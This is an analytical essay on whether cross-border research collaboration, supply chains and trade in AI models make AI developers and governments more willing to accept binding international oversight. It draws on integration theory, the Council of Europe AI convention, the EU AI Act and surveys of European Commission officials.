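# Do cross-border professional and economic ties lead AI developers to accept binding international oversight?

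## The claim, the kinds of tie and what counts as acceptance

Artificial intelligence (AI) development crosses borders at almost every stage. Researchers train in one country, take jobs in another and write papers with colleagues in a third. Companies buy chips abroad, sell to foreign customers, take foreign capital and build on models that foreign rivals have published. The law is far less international, since national governments make most of the rules and the international texts on AI mostly contain advice for those governments. Some people who want stronger control hope that cross-border ties will help close this gap, because they expect researchers and firms with many foreign connections to accept a shared authority over their work more readily than people who work only within one country.

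The claim concerns two kinds of tie. Professional ties join people who do the same work in different countries, through joint papers, training abroad, shared conferences and service in international bodies. Economic ties join firms, through sales, supply, investment or the use of each other's technology. The two need separate evidence because either often exists without the other. An engineer whose employer sells in forty countries, for example, may not have a single colleague abroad. Ties can also be one-sided. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that depend on AI systems from elsewhere and had little part in shaping the rules for them. Such a tie may give the dependent side a reason to want common rules and the other side a reason to leave things as they are.

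Binding international oversight here means legal duties under an authority beyond the actor's own state that can check compliance and impose consequences. The actors that might accept it are individual AI researchers, the companies that develop AI or supply its chips, and the governments with authority over them.

### One inference, three claims

The strongest version of the inference doesn't depend on anyone being high-minded. A researcher who has worked for years with foreign colleagues knows which of them are careful, trusts much the same evidence as they do, and can see that a dangerous system built in one country may do harm in all of them. Such a researcher would see a foreign inspector as another colleague. A company that sells in thirty countries has to follow thirty sets of rules and would often save money if there were only one. If it worries about safety, it also has a reason to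 want a rule that binds its foreign rivals, since it may lose the market to them if it alone is cautious. Governments know less about advanced AI than the people who build it, and they turn to those people for advice. Once scientists and industry both say they could accept a common authority, a government loses two of its best excuses for refusing one. AI looks like a favourable case because a handful of companies train the most capable models and get their chips from even fewer suppliers.

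There are three claims in this, and each could be true while the next is false.

The claim is that AI researchers and companies with more ties abroad favour international oversight more than those with fewer. A decent survey could settle this for researchers, and comparing public positions could partly settle it for companies.

The claim is that ties cause support for oversight. A correlation between the two isn't enough to show this, because people choose their ties. Someone who already thinks well of international institutions is more likely to take a fellowship in Zurich, so a later survey would find well-travelled researchers in favour of oversight even if the travel had changed nobody's mind. This is called a selection effect. The rival explanation is socialisation, a lasting change in a person's views that comes from taking part in a group or institution. To detect it, researchers have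 to follow the same people over time or find a chance event that sent some abroad and kept similar people at home. If selection explains the whole pattern, a foundation that pays for exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories won't increase acceptance of oversight, though the exchanges may have many other benefits.

The claim that support leads to binding law is about governments. Scientists who share a view of a problem have sometimes moved states to act on it, but a treaty needs the consent of states, and a government could decline inspections even if every AI researcher in the country favoured them.

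### Where the idea comes from

The inference is older than AI. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany proposed building peace through practical agencies, each with a single task, such as running railways or fighting disease, and as much authority as that task needed. He expected people to come to value the agencies that served them, and cooperation in one field to make it easier in the next. This approach is called functionalism. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, those who worked on the United Nations Charter considered these ideas, especially when setting up the UN's specialised agencies.

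Karl Deutsch focused on exchanges between countries, rather than on tasks as Mitrany had. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Deutsch and colleagues studied how groups of countries had stopped expecting to fight one another, and gave a large role to the flow of messages, goods and people between them. Some of these "security communities" had merged under one government, while others, like the United States and Canada, had kept separate governments. Deutsch and colleagues found that the second kind was easier to build and preserve. This complicates citing Deutsch in favour of common rules, because dense transactions could bring peace and trust while leaving each state fully in charge of itself.

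Ernst Haas connected ties to authority more directly. *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) is a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six states placed two industries under a High Authority that could make decisions binding on firms. Haas observed that once trade unions, industry associations and political parties saw that the new body was making decisions they cared about, they lobbied it, found allies from other countries, and in time pressed for the Community to take on more. He defined political integration as this shift of loyalties, expectations and activity towards a new centre with jurisdiction over the old states. The theory that grew from the study became known as neofunctionalism. Governments set up the High Authority over the protests of French steelmakers, and much of the support for it came afterwards. Haas's evidence therefore suggests that an authority can win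 over the people under it, but it doesn't show whether well-connected firms will ask for an authority that doesn't exist yet.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), described a world in which societies are connected in many ways, many of them outside the control of foreign ministries, and governments therefore need common rules on a growing list of subjects. They also distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability, which the hopeful version of the argument tends to leave out. A country is sensitive to a foreign supplier if a disruption hurts it before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerable if the disruption would still hurt it after it had done everything it could to adjust. Two countries may trade heavily while only one of them is vulnerable, which gives the other a means of pressure. The same chip trade can therefore give one government a reason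 to negotiate and another a reason to threaten.

Stanley Hoffmann had already made the most damaging reply to the functionalists in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). It appeared just after the French president Charles de Gaulle had kept France out of the European Community's main decision-making body for about half a year, partly to stop a move to majority voting. Hoffmann argued that governments will pool control over matters like tariffs, where a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. They won't do so on security and national standing, because a bad bargain there may be impossible to repair and they prefer risks they control. Haas came part of the way towards this view. By the late 1960s he had granted that de Gaulle had exposed a weakness in the theory, which was that loyalties based only on practical advantage are shallow. In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*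 (1975), Haas went further and judged that the theory was no longer a good guide even to western Europe, where governments were handling new problems in whatever grouping suited them, without moving steadily towards one centre.

A lot therefore depends on whether governments see AI as an economic matter, like coal, or a security matter, like an army. It is plainly a bit of both, so neither Haas's early optimism nor Hoffmann's scepticism can be applied to AI unchanged.

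### Five steps of acceptance

"Acceptance" can mean anything from a favorable answer in a survey to shutting down a product on a foreign official's order. It helps to distinguish five levels of commitment.

1. A favourable opinion. In a survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019, machine-learning researchers expressed high trust in international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. The answer cost them nothing.
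2. A public call. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect and audit.
3. A voluntary pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, among them China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits set in advance.
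4. A legal duty. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, and the developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.
5. Obedience to an unwelcome decision. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it about four weeks later, with changes the authority had asked for.

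The Italian case is the closest example of the fifth step, though an imperfect one, because a national regulator issued the order under privacy law. Governments have barely been tested on this step, because outside the EU no international body has the power to order a state to stop or change an AI project.

Each step requires more than the last, but a company need not take them in order. It can lobby against a law and then comply with it, which puts it on the fourth step without any sign of the first. It can also stay on a low step for reasons that have little to do with conviction. Calling for a world inspectorate carries little risk if the caller expects it never to exist. Legislatures can also stay on a low step. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament backed, by 405 votes to 133,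 a resolution that among much else called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote shows a clear majority at the second step, but it created no duty for any developer.

What counts as acceptance also depends on who is accepting. Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, which presented it as a framework for working together (Council of Europe, 2026). Microsoft could not have joined the Council's AI treaty, because only states and the EU can. A company legally accepts oversight by staying in a market and following its rules, while a government does so by ratifying a treaty. A researcher can do neither, and can only vote, advise, publish or refuse certain work.

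### What makes a rule binding

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides "binding", which lawyers tend to treat as a yes-or-no matter, into three properties that each come in degrees. Obligation is how far a rule legally commits those under it, so that a breach has legal consequences and a change in their interests is no longer an adequate excuse. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how far they have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

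Obligation, precision and delegation can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost nothing, since no outside body rules on whether a party has complied. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East–West understandings on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and deliberately not binding. Abbott and colleagues reserve the phrase "hard" legalization for arrangements where all three properties, or at least obligation and delegation, are high.

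The effect of a vague rule depends on who interprets it. Without a court or agency, states interpret the rule themselves, usually in their own favour. If a court or agency does the interpreting, vagueness gives it more power, which is why the United States pressed for tight definitions of crimes when states negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998. The trade-off is sharp for AI because the technology changes too quickly for precise rules to stay relevant for long, yet a wary government is likely to refuse a vague rule that someone else interprets.

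Drafters can also soften an obligation while keeping its form. Most arms-control agreements let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. A treaty on advanced AI would very likely contain the same clause, which would let the leading AI powers leave a "binding" agreement on their own judgment.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, because if law meant only rules that are obeyed, nobody could ask whether law makes a difference. The fourth and fifth steps of acceptance are separate for the same reason. Binding international oversight, as defined above, requires both obligation and substantial delegation to a body outside the actor's own state.

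### The rules that exist

Only one treaty on AI purports to be binding, and it falls well short of that bar. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain measures" on matters such as transparency, accountability and privacy, but leaves most of the content to the party (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party oversees its own compliance. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. On the scheme above, the convention has high obligation, low precision and low delegation, the same combination that Abbott and colleagues assign to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer.

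The treaty excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, which covers much of what frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) do before a release. Its rules apply directly to public bodies, but for private companies each party may choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. The treaty fits the pattern Hoffmann described, since states agreed to common rules but kept security out of them.

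The treaty isn't in force either. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even with four more ratifications the day after that count, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. China, home to many of the strongest developers outside the United States, cannot yet join. Only Council members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft the text may sign, and the Council of Europe does not list China among them. A later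 invitation would need the unanimous consent of the parties.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the stalled treaty, points out that under the general law of treaties even a signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It also relays the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law", which describes how states get credit for backing a binding treaty before it requires much of them. One reason it gives for the delay is that ratification would start the work of the conference of the parties, which could over time build shared expectations of how states should govern AI. If governments hesitate even over a body with no power to punish, the third claim, that support leads to binding law, is hard to support.

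The Vienna ozone convention is a more hopeful precedent. It was nearly as loose as the AI treaty, but within two years its parties had added the precise Montreal Protocol. Okolo and Raji similarly see the African Union's 2024 AI strategy as non-binding guidance on which a binding regional instrument could later be based. The AI treaty, however, hasn't yet got through its first round of ratifications.

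The EU's AI Act works differently. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 AI documents from supranational bodies, and the Act was the only regulation among them. EU regulations bind companies directly, and this one also applies to providers outside the EU if their systems' results have effects inside it. For an American or Chinese company, it is therefore a market-access rule, one that a foreign firm must obey to sell in a territory, whether or not its home state agreed. The EU has said it will carry out the Council of Europe treaty's duties on private companies through the same Act, so the treaty so far adds little for firms in the European market.

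Texts without legal force far outnumber these two. The AI recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 46 adherents, and the one from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has 193. Both address governments. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on the evidence without prescribing policy, and a global dialogue for governments and others to discuss that evidence.

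| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can check, and with what consequences | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, including foreign ones, and EU member states | The European Commission and national regulators, with fines and limits on market access | In force since August 2024; the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |
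| Council of Europe convention | Nobody fully yet; later the states that ratify, and companies only through those states' measures | Each party's own bodies, plus a conference that can recommend | Not in force; 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, on 23 October |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Nobody | No power to check or punish | Established in August 2025 |
| Voluntary codes (OECD, UNESCO, Seoul pledges) | Nobody in law; governments or companies make political promises | Mostly self-reporting and public criticism | Open to continued use or abandonment by those who made the promises |

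## How closely AI developers are tied across borders

Ties between AI developers in different countries are fairly easy to count, because papers list their authors and companies announce their deals. It is harder to tell how much either side would lose if a tie broke. Judging whether these ties lead developers to accept binding oversight requires both facts. The number of people who work with foreigners matters most if doing so makes them more willing to accept a common authority. But if firms obey foreign rules because they depend on a foreign supplier or market, it matters more how quickly they could find another, which is close to what Keohane and Nye called vulnerability.

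### Joint papers

Researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries. They wrote more than 46,000 in a decade, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

Joint US-Chinese AI papers quintupled after 2010 and reached 9,660 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), a summary of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. The 2020 figure had been above 10,000, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* (2022). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the next edition of the index instead showed joint work growing by 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate since 2010. The two editions differ on whether the number rose or fell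 that year, so the safest reading is that it had stopped growing.

Later evidence suggests that international collaboration has declined. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* found that international papers' share of machine-learning research fell from 2020 to 2024, and linked the fall to less collaboration between China and the United States. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who mapped 1.4 million AI publications, found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021 and called the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation".

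The trend also differs between the United States and China. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) examined nearly half a million AI papers published up to 2021. It found that American authors were increasingly likely to work with Chinese ones, while Chinese authors had become slightly less likely to work with Americans since 2017. Both can be true because the joint papers are measured as a share of each country's total, and China's total was growing fast.

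American and Chinese institutions collaborated on 141 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but these made up less than 3% of the 5,290 papers there, according to *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, a WIRED analysis from January 2026.

The pattern is similar in AI safety research, but the data are more limited. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and remained so. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their count stops just before governments began to set up AI safety institutes. This gap matters because safety researchers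 are the people most likely to staff an international inspectorate.

These figures count links but reveal little about how much each country depends on the others, and other measures suggest that this dependence is uneven. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) treated two countries as linked if their researchers co-wrote papers far more often than chance would predict. For 2017–2021, it found the United States linked to 46 countries and China to 17, mostly neighbours and allies. If the two stopped working together, American researchers would have established partners in more countries than Chinese researchers would.

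*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) also found that, across all of science, Chinese researchers were far more inclined to cite American work than American researchers were to cite Chinese work. Leadership of joint teams, however, has become more equal. Physics World's *Scientific collaborations increasingly more likely to be led by Chinese scientists* describes a study that estimated who led each of almost six million international papers. Scientists at Chinese institutions made up 30% of the leaders of US–China teams in 2010–2012 and 45% in 2023.

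### Where researchers trained and where they work

Co-authorship figures don't show which researchers have moved between countries. Databases assign a paper to countries based on where its authors' employers are, so a paper by two graduates of a Beijing university who both work in California counts as American.

The best-known attempt to track where AI researchers come from and where they work is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It sampled NeurIPS authors and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for where they came from. Of the 2022 authors, 47% had earned that degree in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 18% had earned it in the United States. American institutions employed 42% of them, down from 59%, while Chinese institutions employed 28%, up from 11%. Within American institutions, graduates of Chinese universities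 slightly outnumbered graduates of American ones.

Chinese researchers remained a very large part of American AI, while fewer researchers of any origin were leaving home. The share working outside the country of their first degree fell by 13 percentage points in those three years, to 42%. Most of those who had already moved stayed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, checked on 100 leading Chinese-trained researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions.

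The newer Chinese developers have drawn much less on this migration. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had written papers for DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The argument from shared training therefore applies better to Chinese-born staff at American laboratories than to DeepSeek's researchers.

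### Rules that exclude people

Professional ties also depend on permission, and in 2025 and 2026 conferences, companies and governments withdrew some of it.

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook that explicitly tied paper submissions to American sanctions law for the first time. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation said it could not offer services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026) reported that the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, condemned the rule four days later as political interference in scholarship.

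The NeurIPS foundation withdrew the rule within a few days and apologised. It said the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected policy welcomed all institutions and individuals that complied with the law, as in earlier years. But the Chinese association kept its countermeasure of not counting papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). This gave Chinese scientists a career reason to stay away that year. One researcher at a Chinese university, whose co-authors worked in several regions and companies, said it was difficult to decide whether to submit.

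In September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped serving any organisation more than half owned by entities in China or another country it classed as adversarial, wherever the organisation was incorporated. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports an executive's estimate that the change could cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. Anthropic chose to lose that business, which counts against the theory that firms protect their foreign ties because those ties are profitable.

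In June 2026 the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but shut off the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public. Gold (2026) noted in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that the restriction also covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The order showed that a government can cut professional ties even within one office, since an engineer could lose access to a model that a colleague was still allowed to use.

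Chinese authorities have also put pressure on cross-border ties. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Why academics' ties may not be frontier developers' ties

Most of the people counted in the co-authorship figures work at universities. A treaty on advanced AI would mainly need to bind frontier developers, which seem to have fewer open ties.

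Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in Beijing in 1998, shows how close a company's ties across borders could once be. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues credit the design with greatly advancing the field. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted the papers at leading AI conferences that companies wrote with universities. Microsoft Research Asia had the most, with 612, compared with 544 for China's Alibaba, 98 for Meta, 57 for Google and 21 for Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the top ten. The share of papers that companies and universities wrote together rose until about 2021 and has fallen since.

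This evidence is indirect, because a paper by a company and a university may involve only one country. A different choice of conferences might also have changed the ranking. Still, the evidence fits what is known about how these firms work. American frontier developers mostly keep their models' designs secret, so their staff can hardly share them with outside colleagues, whether in the United States or China. A survey of conference authors may therefore find plenty of international experience but miss the staff whose work an inspector would most want to see.

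### The supply chain of one model

Frontier developers have far stronger economic ties. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is useful for tracing these ties because the company named Nvidia chips in Microsoft data centres as the main equipment it uses for training.

Nvidia, in California, designs chips that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes. To print the finest layers of circuitry, TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. ASML buys the machines' mirrors from Zeiss and their main lasers from Trumpf, both German, and makes the light source at a subsidiary in San Diego. Each processor also needs stacks of fast memory, mostly from South Korea. Microsoft then installs the chips in data centres and supplies the computing power to OpenAI, which has raised money from Japan, Abu Dhabi and the United States.

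| Stage | Main suppliers and their countries | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | AMD, Google or Amazon (all United States), once engineers had adapted the software |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), with German and American parts | Nobody for the finest layers; Nikon and Canon (Japan) sell older types |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung (South Korea) or Intel (United States), after redesign and in smaller volume |
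| Memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Samsung (South Korea) or Micron (United States) |
| Data centres | Microsoft (United States) | Amazon, Oracle, Google and others |
| Capital | Microsoft (United States), SoftBank (Japan), MGX (United Arab Emirates) | Many other funds and technology companies |
| Customers | Users and firms in most countries, though not China | Other customers, unless a whole large market closed |

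The second column lists links and the third gives a rough idea of dependence. A wider set of links does not always mean greater dependence. OpenAI's widest foreign ties are with customers, and it could lose most of them one at a time without much harm. Its narrowest is with a Dutch company it buys nothing from directly, but losing that tie would stop the production of new frontier chips.

Substitute suppliers can also depend on the same companies. OpenAI agreed to buy chips from AMD in October 2025, and other developers train on chips that Google or Amazon design. But TSMC makes nearly all of these too, so switching designers doesn't end the dependence on Taiwan. Samsung and Intel could make some of the chips instead, but they also use ASML's lithography machines. TSMC has begun to make Nvidia chips in Arizona, which reduces the risk from a crisis in the Taiwan Strait but leaves developers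 dependent on TSMC.

Some of this dependence is mutual. ASML has only a handful of customers for its most advanced machines and couldn't easily replace TSMC. Chinese developers are in a weaker position. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, accuses them of relying on smuggled American-designed chips and using overseas data centres to get around US export rules. Huawei offers a domestic alternative, but China's chipmakers have struggled to match TSMC without ASML's best machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one, so replacing ASML takes years even with very heavy government spending.

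Foreign customers of American models learned in June 2026 that they were dependent on them. The government's order reached Anthropic late on a Friday afternoon, and the company switched off both models that evening. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped the United States wouldn't use this leverage. Gomez sells an alternative and so had an interest in saying this, but the leverage was real, because customers who reach a model over the internet can lose access within hours.

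### Chinese models in American products

Chinese developers also supply finished models to other countries. Most of the leading ones publish open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own computers and alter it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

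On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation into this trade. The investigation began in April with letters to companies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the full text of their findings.

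Their three main examples show different degrees of reliance. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reports that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, used a US model for harder code-review tasks and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, for simpler ones. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, told the committees that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility" and closed ones only a limited amount. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, relied on a Chinese model most, building its own coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

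*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the American traffic measured by OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. The chairmen warn that billing data of this kind could greatly understate use, because nobody pays OpenRouter to run a model on their own machines. The data is also biased in the other direction, because people who use a routing service are already shopping around and are probably more willing than the average company to try a cheap Chinese model. The size of both errors is unknown, so the 60% can't be taken as an estimate for the whole economy.

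Price explains much of the appeal. The chairmen found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text by which providers charge. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs about five times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro for generated text, according to list prices in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

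Garbarino and Moolenaar compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which spread among small American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They think AI models could be a worse problem, since companies can copy, alter and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from, and replacing one can take months. They also expect licence terms to become stricter. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

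American companies' heavy use of Chinese models is good evidence of extensive ties across borders but, so far, weak evidence that the companies depend on those models. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. By then it belonged to SpaceX, which develops competing models. DoorDash already had an American supplier for its harder work. Moonshot can't switch off a copy on an American company's own servers, whereas Anthropic could cut off its customers' access in an evening. The companies using Chinese models mainly risk losing future versions and low prices.

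Downloading a model also creates very little of the relationship that the hopeful argument assumes. An American engineer can adapt Kimi without ever speaking to anyone at Moonshot, and Moonshot's staff may not know that the engineer exists. In the WIRED analysis, 63 NeurIPS papers with American authors used Qwen and 106 with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models, but many of those researchers may never have met the people who made the models.

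## Whether working across borders changes what people want

Joint projects, foreign posts and jobs in international bodies bring people together for months or years, which downloading a model does not. If cross-border ties make anyone more willing to accept a shared authority, the change should appear among these people.

Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI, and the best of it concerns officials of the European Union. It is still useful here because any effect of working across borders should be easier to find among these officials than among AI researchers. Many of the officials have worked with foreign colleagues every day for decades, inside an existing authority. AI researchers get far less contact than that from a conference or a joint paper.

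### Three ways contact could change a view

*International Institutions and Socialization in Europe* (Checkel, 2005) considers three mechanisms of socialization: strategic calculation, role playing and "normative suasion", which roughly means persuading people that something is right. Any of these could affect an engineer who leaves an AI company to spend three years at an international inspectorate.

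If an inspector recruited from industry is calculating, she defends the inspectorate because her salary and next promotion depend on it, and her support will change when those rewards do. If she is playing a role, she learns what people expect of an inspector and does it, without often asking herself whether she agrees, and she may well stop when she returns to industry. If her colleagues persuade her, for example by taking her through an accident that a company hid from its regulator, she comes to believe that companies should not judge their own safety. She will probably still believe this back in industry, even when it is awkward for her.

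Cross-border ties are likely to build support for binding oversight only if they persuade people, or at least form a habit that lasts after they return home. The people whose consent matters mostly work for companies and governments, and someone who supported oversight only while abroad won't help much after returning. Unfortunately, people can give the same answer to a questionnaire whether they are persuaded, calculating or playing a role.

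### How selection can imitate an effect

A selection effect can be large enough to look like an influence of working abroad. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 AI researchers are internationalists, meaning that they thought well of international institutions before they started work. Suppose also that 30% of the internationalists and 10% of the others take a post abroad, and that the posts change nobody's mind. Wherever they work, 80% of the internationalists and 40% of the others support binding oversight.

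| | Took a post abroad | Stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Internationalists | 150, of whom 120 support oversight | 350, of whom 280 support oversight |
| Others | 50, of whom 20 support oversight | 450, of whom 180 support oversight |
| Everyone | 200, of whom 140 support oversight (70%) | 800, of whom 460 support oversight (57.5%) |

Sending all 1,000 researchers abroad would leave the number of supporters unchanged at 600, even though a survey beforehand would find a gap of 12.5 percentage points, which many people would take as decent evidence for exchange programmes.

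In this example, comparing internationalists only with other internationalists would make the gap disappear. But surveys usually reach people after they have been abroad, when an internationalist outlook could be a result of the post as well as a reason for taking it.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If a ministry sends its most stubborn negotiators abroad, they may return more sympathetic than they left but still less sympathetic than colleagues who stayed home.

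### Senior officials in Brussels

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, and its staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from any government. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, chose to study the Commission because it seemed the international organisation most likely to change how its staff think, given its unusual power and its large say in whom it hires. If the Commission can't change its officials' views, a weaker body probably can't either.

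Hooghe surveyed the European Commission's most senior permanent officials in 1996, when 105 of 204 completed the questionnaire, and again in 2002, when 93 of 230 did. Hooghe measured support for supranational authority, meaning authority above the member states, with two statements. One was that the Commission should be the government of the European Union. The other, scored in reverse, was that the member states should be the Union's central pillars. Hooghe combined the responses into a score from 1 to 7 for each official.

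The officials were more pro-European than national leaders or the public. Across 13 policy areas, an average of 65% of them wanted decisions made at European level, compared with 56% of national leaders and 53% of the public in other surveys. Over 40% of citizens expected to identify only with their own nation in the near future, while none of the officials surveyed in 2002 did.

Time spent working at the Commission does not seem to explain this support. Hooghe tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. Each additional year at the Commission was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points in support, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, an official would need 71 years to move up by one point.

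An official's home country mattered far more. The best predictor was how much power that country gave to its regions. The predicted score was 3.8 for officials from the most centralised countries and 5.7 for those from the most federal. Hooghe argues that people from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium are already used to several governments sharing authority, so one more level seems less strange to them than to someone from France or Britain. Officials from smaller countries were also more supranational. So were those with left-leaning politics or fewer years in a national civil service, though Hooghe's evidence for these two patterns was weaker.

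Of the survey's results, those for foreign study come closest to testing the effect of professional ties. In a simple comparison, officials who had studied abroad were more supranational in their views, with a correlation of 0.22. After Hooghe controlled for home country, politics and career, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This would be expected if much of the apparent effect of studying abroad came from who went, as in the example of the 1,000 researchers.

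Officials who joined young were an exception. Among the 78 who had entered the Commission before they turned 30, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so a neutral recruit would need about 13 years to move up one point. This fits the idea from psychology that new experiences influence people more when they have few earlier ones to compare them with. But the change is slow, and few international organisations hire many people in their twenties. An AI inspectorate would also have few recruits that young if it needed experienced engineers from industry.

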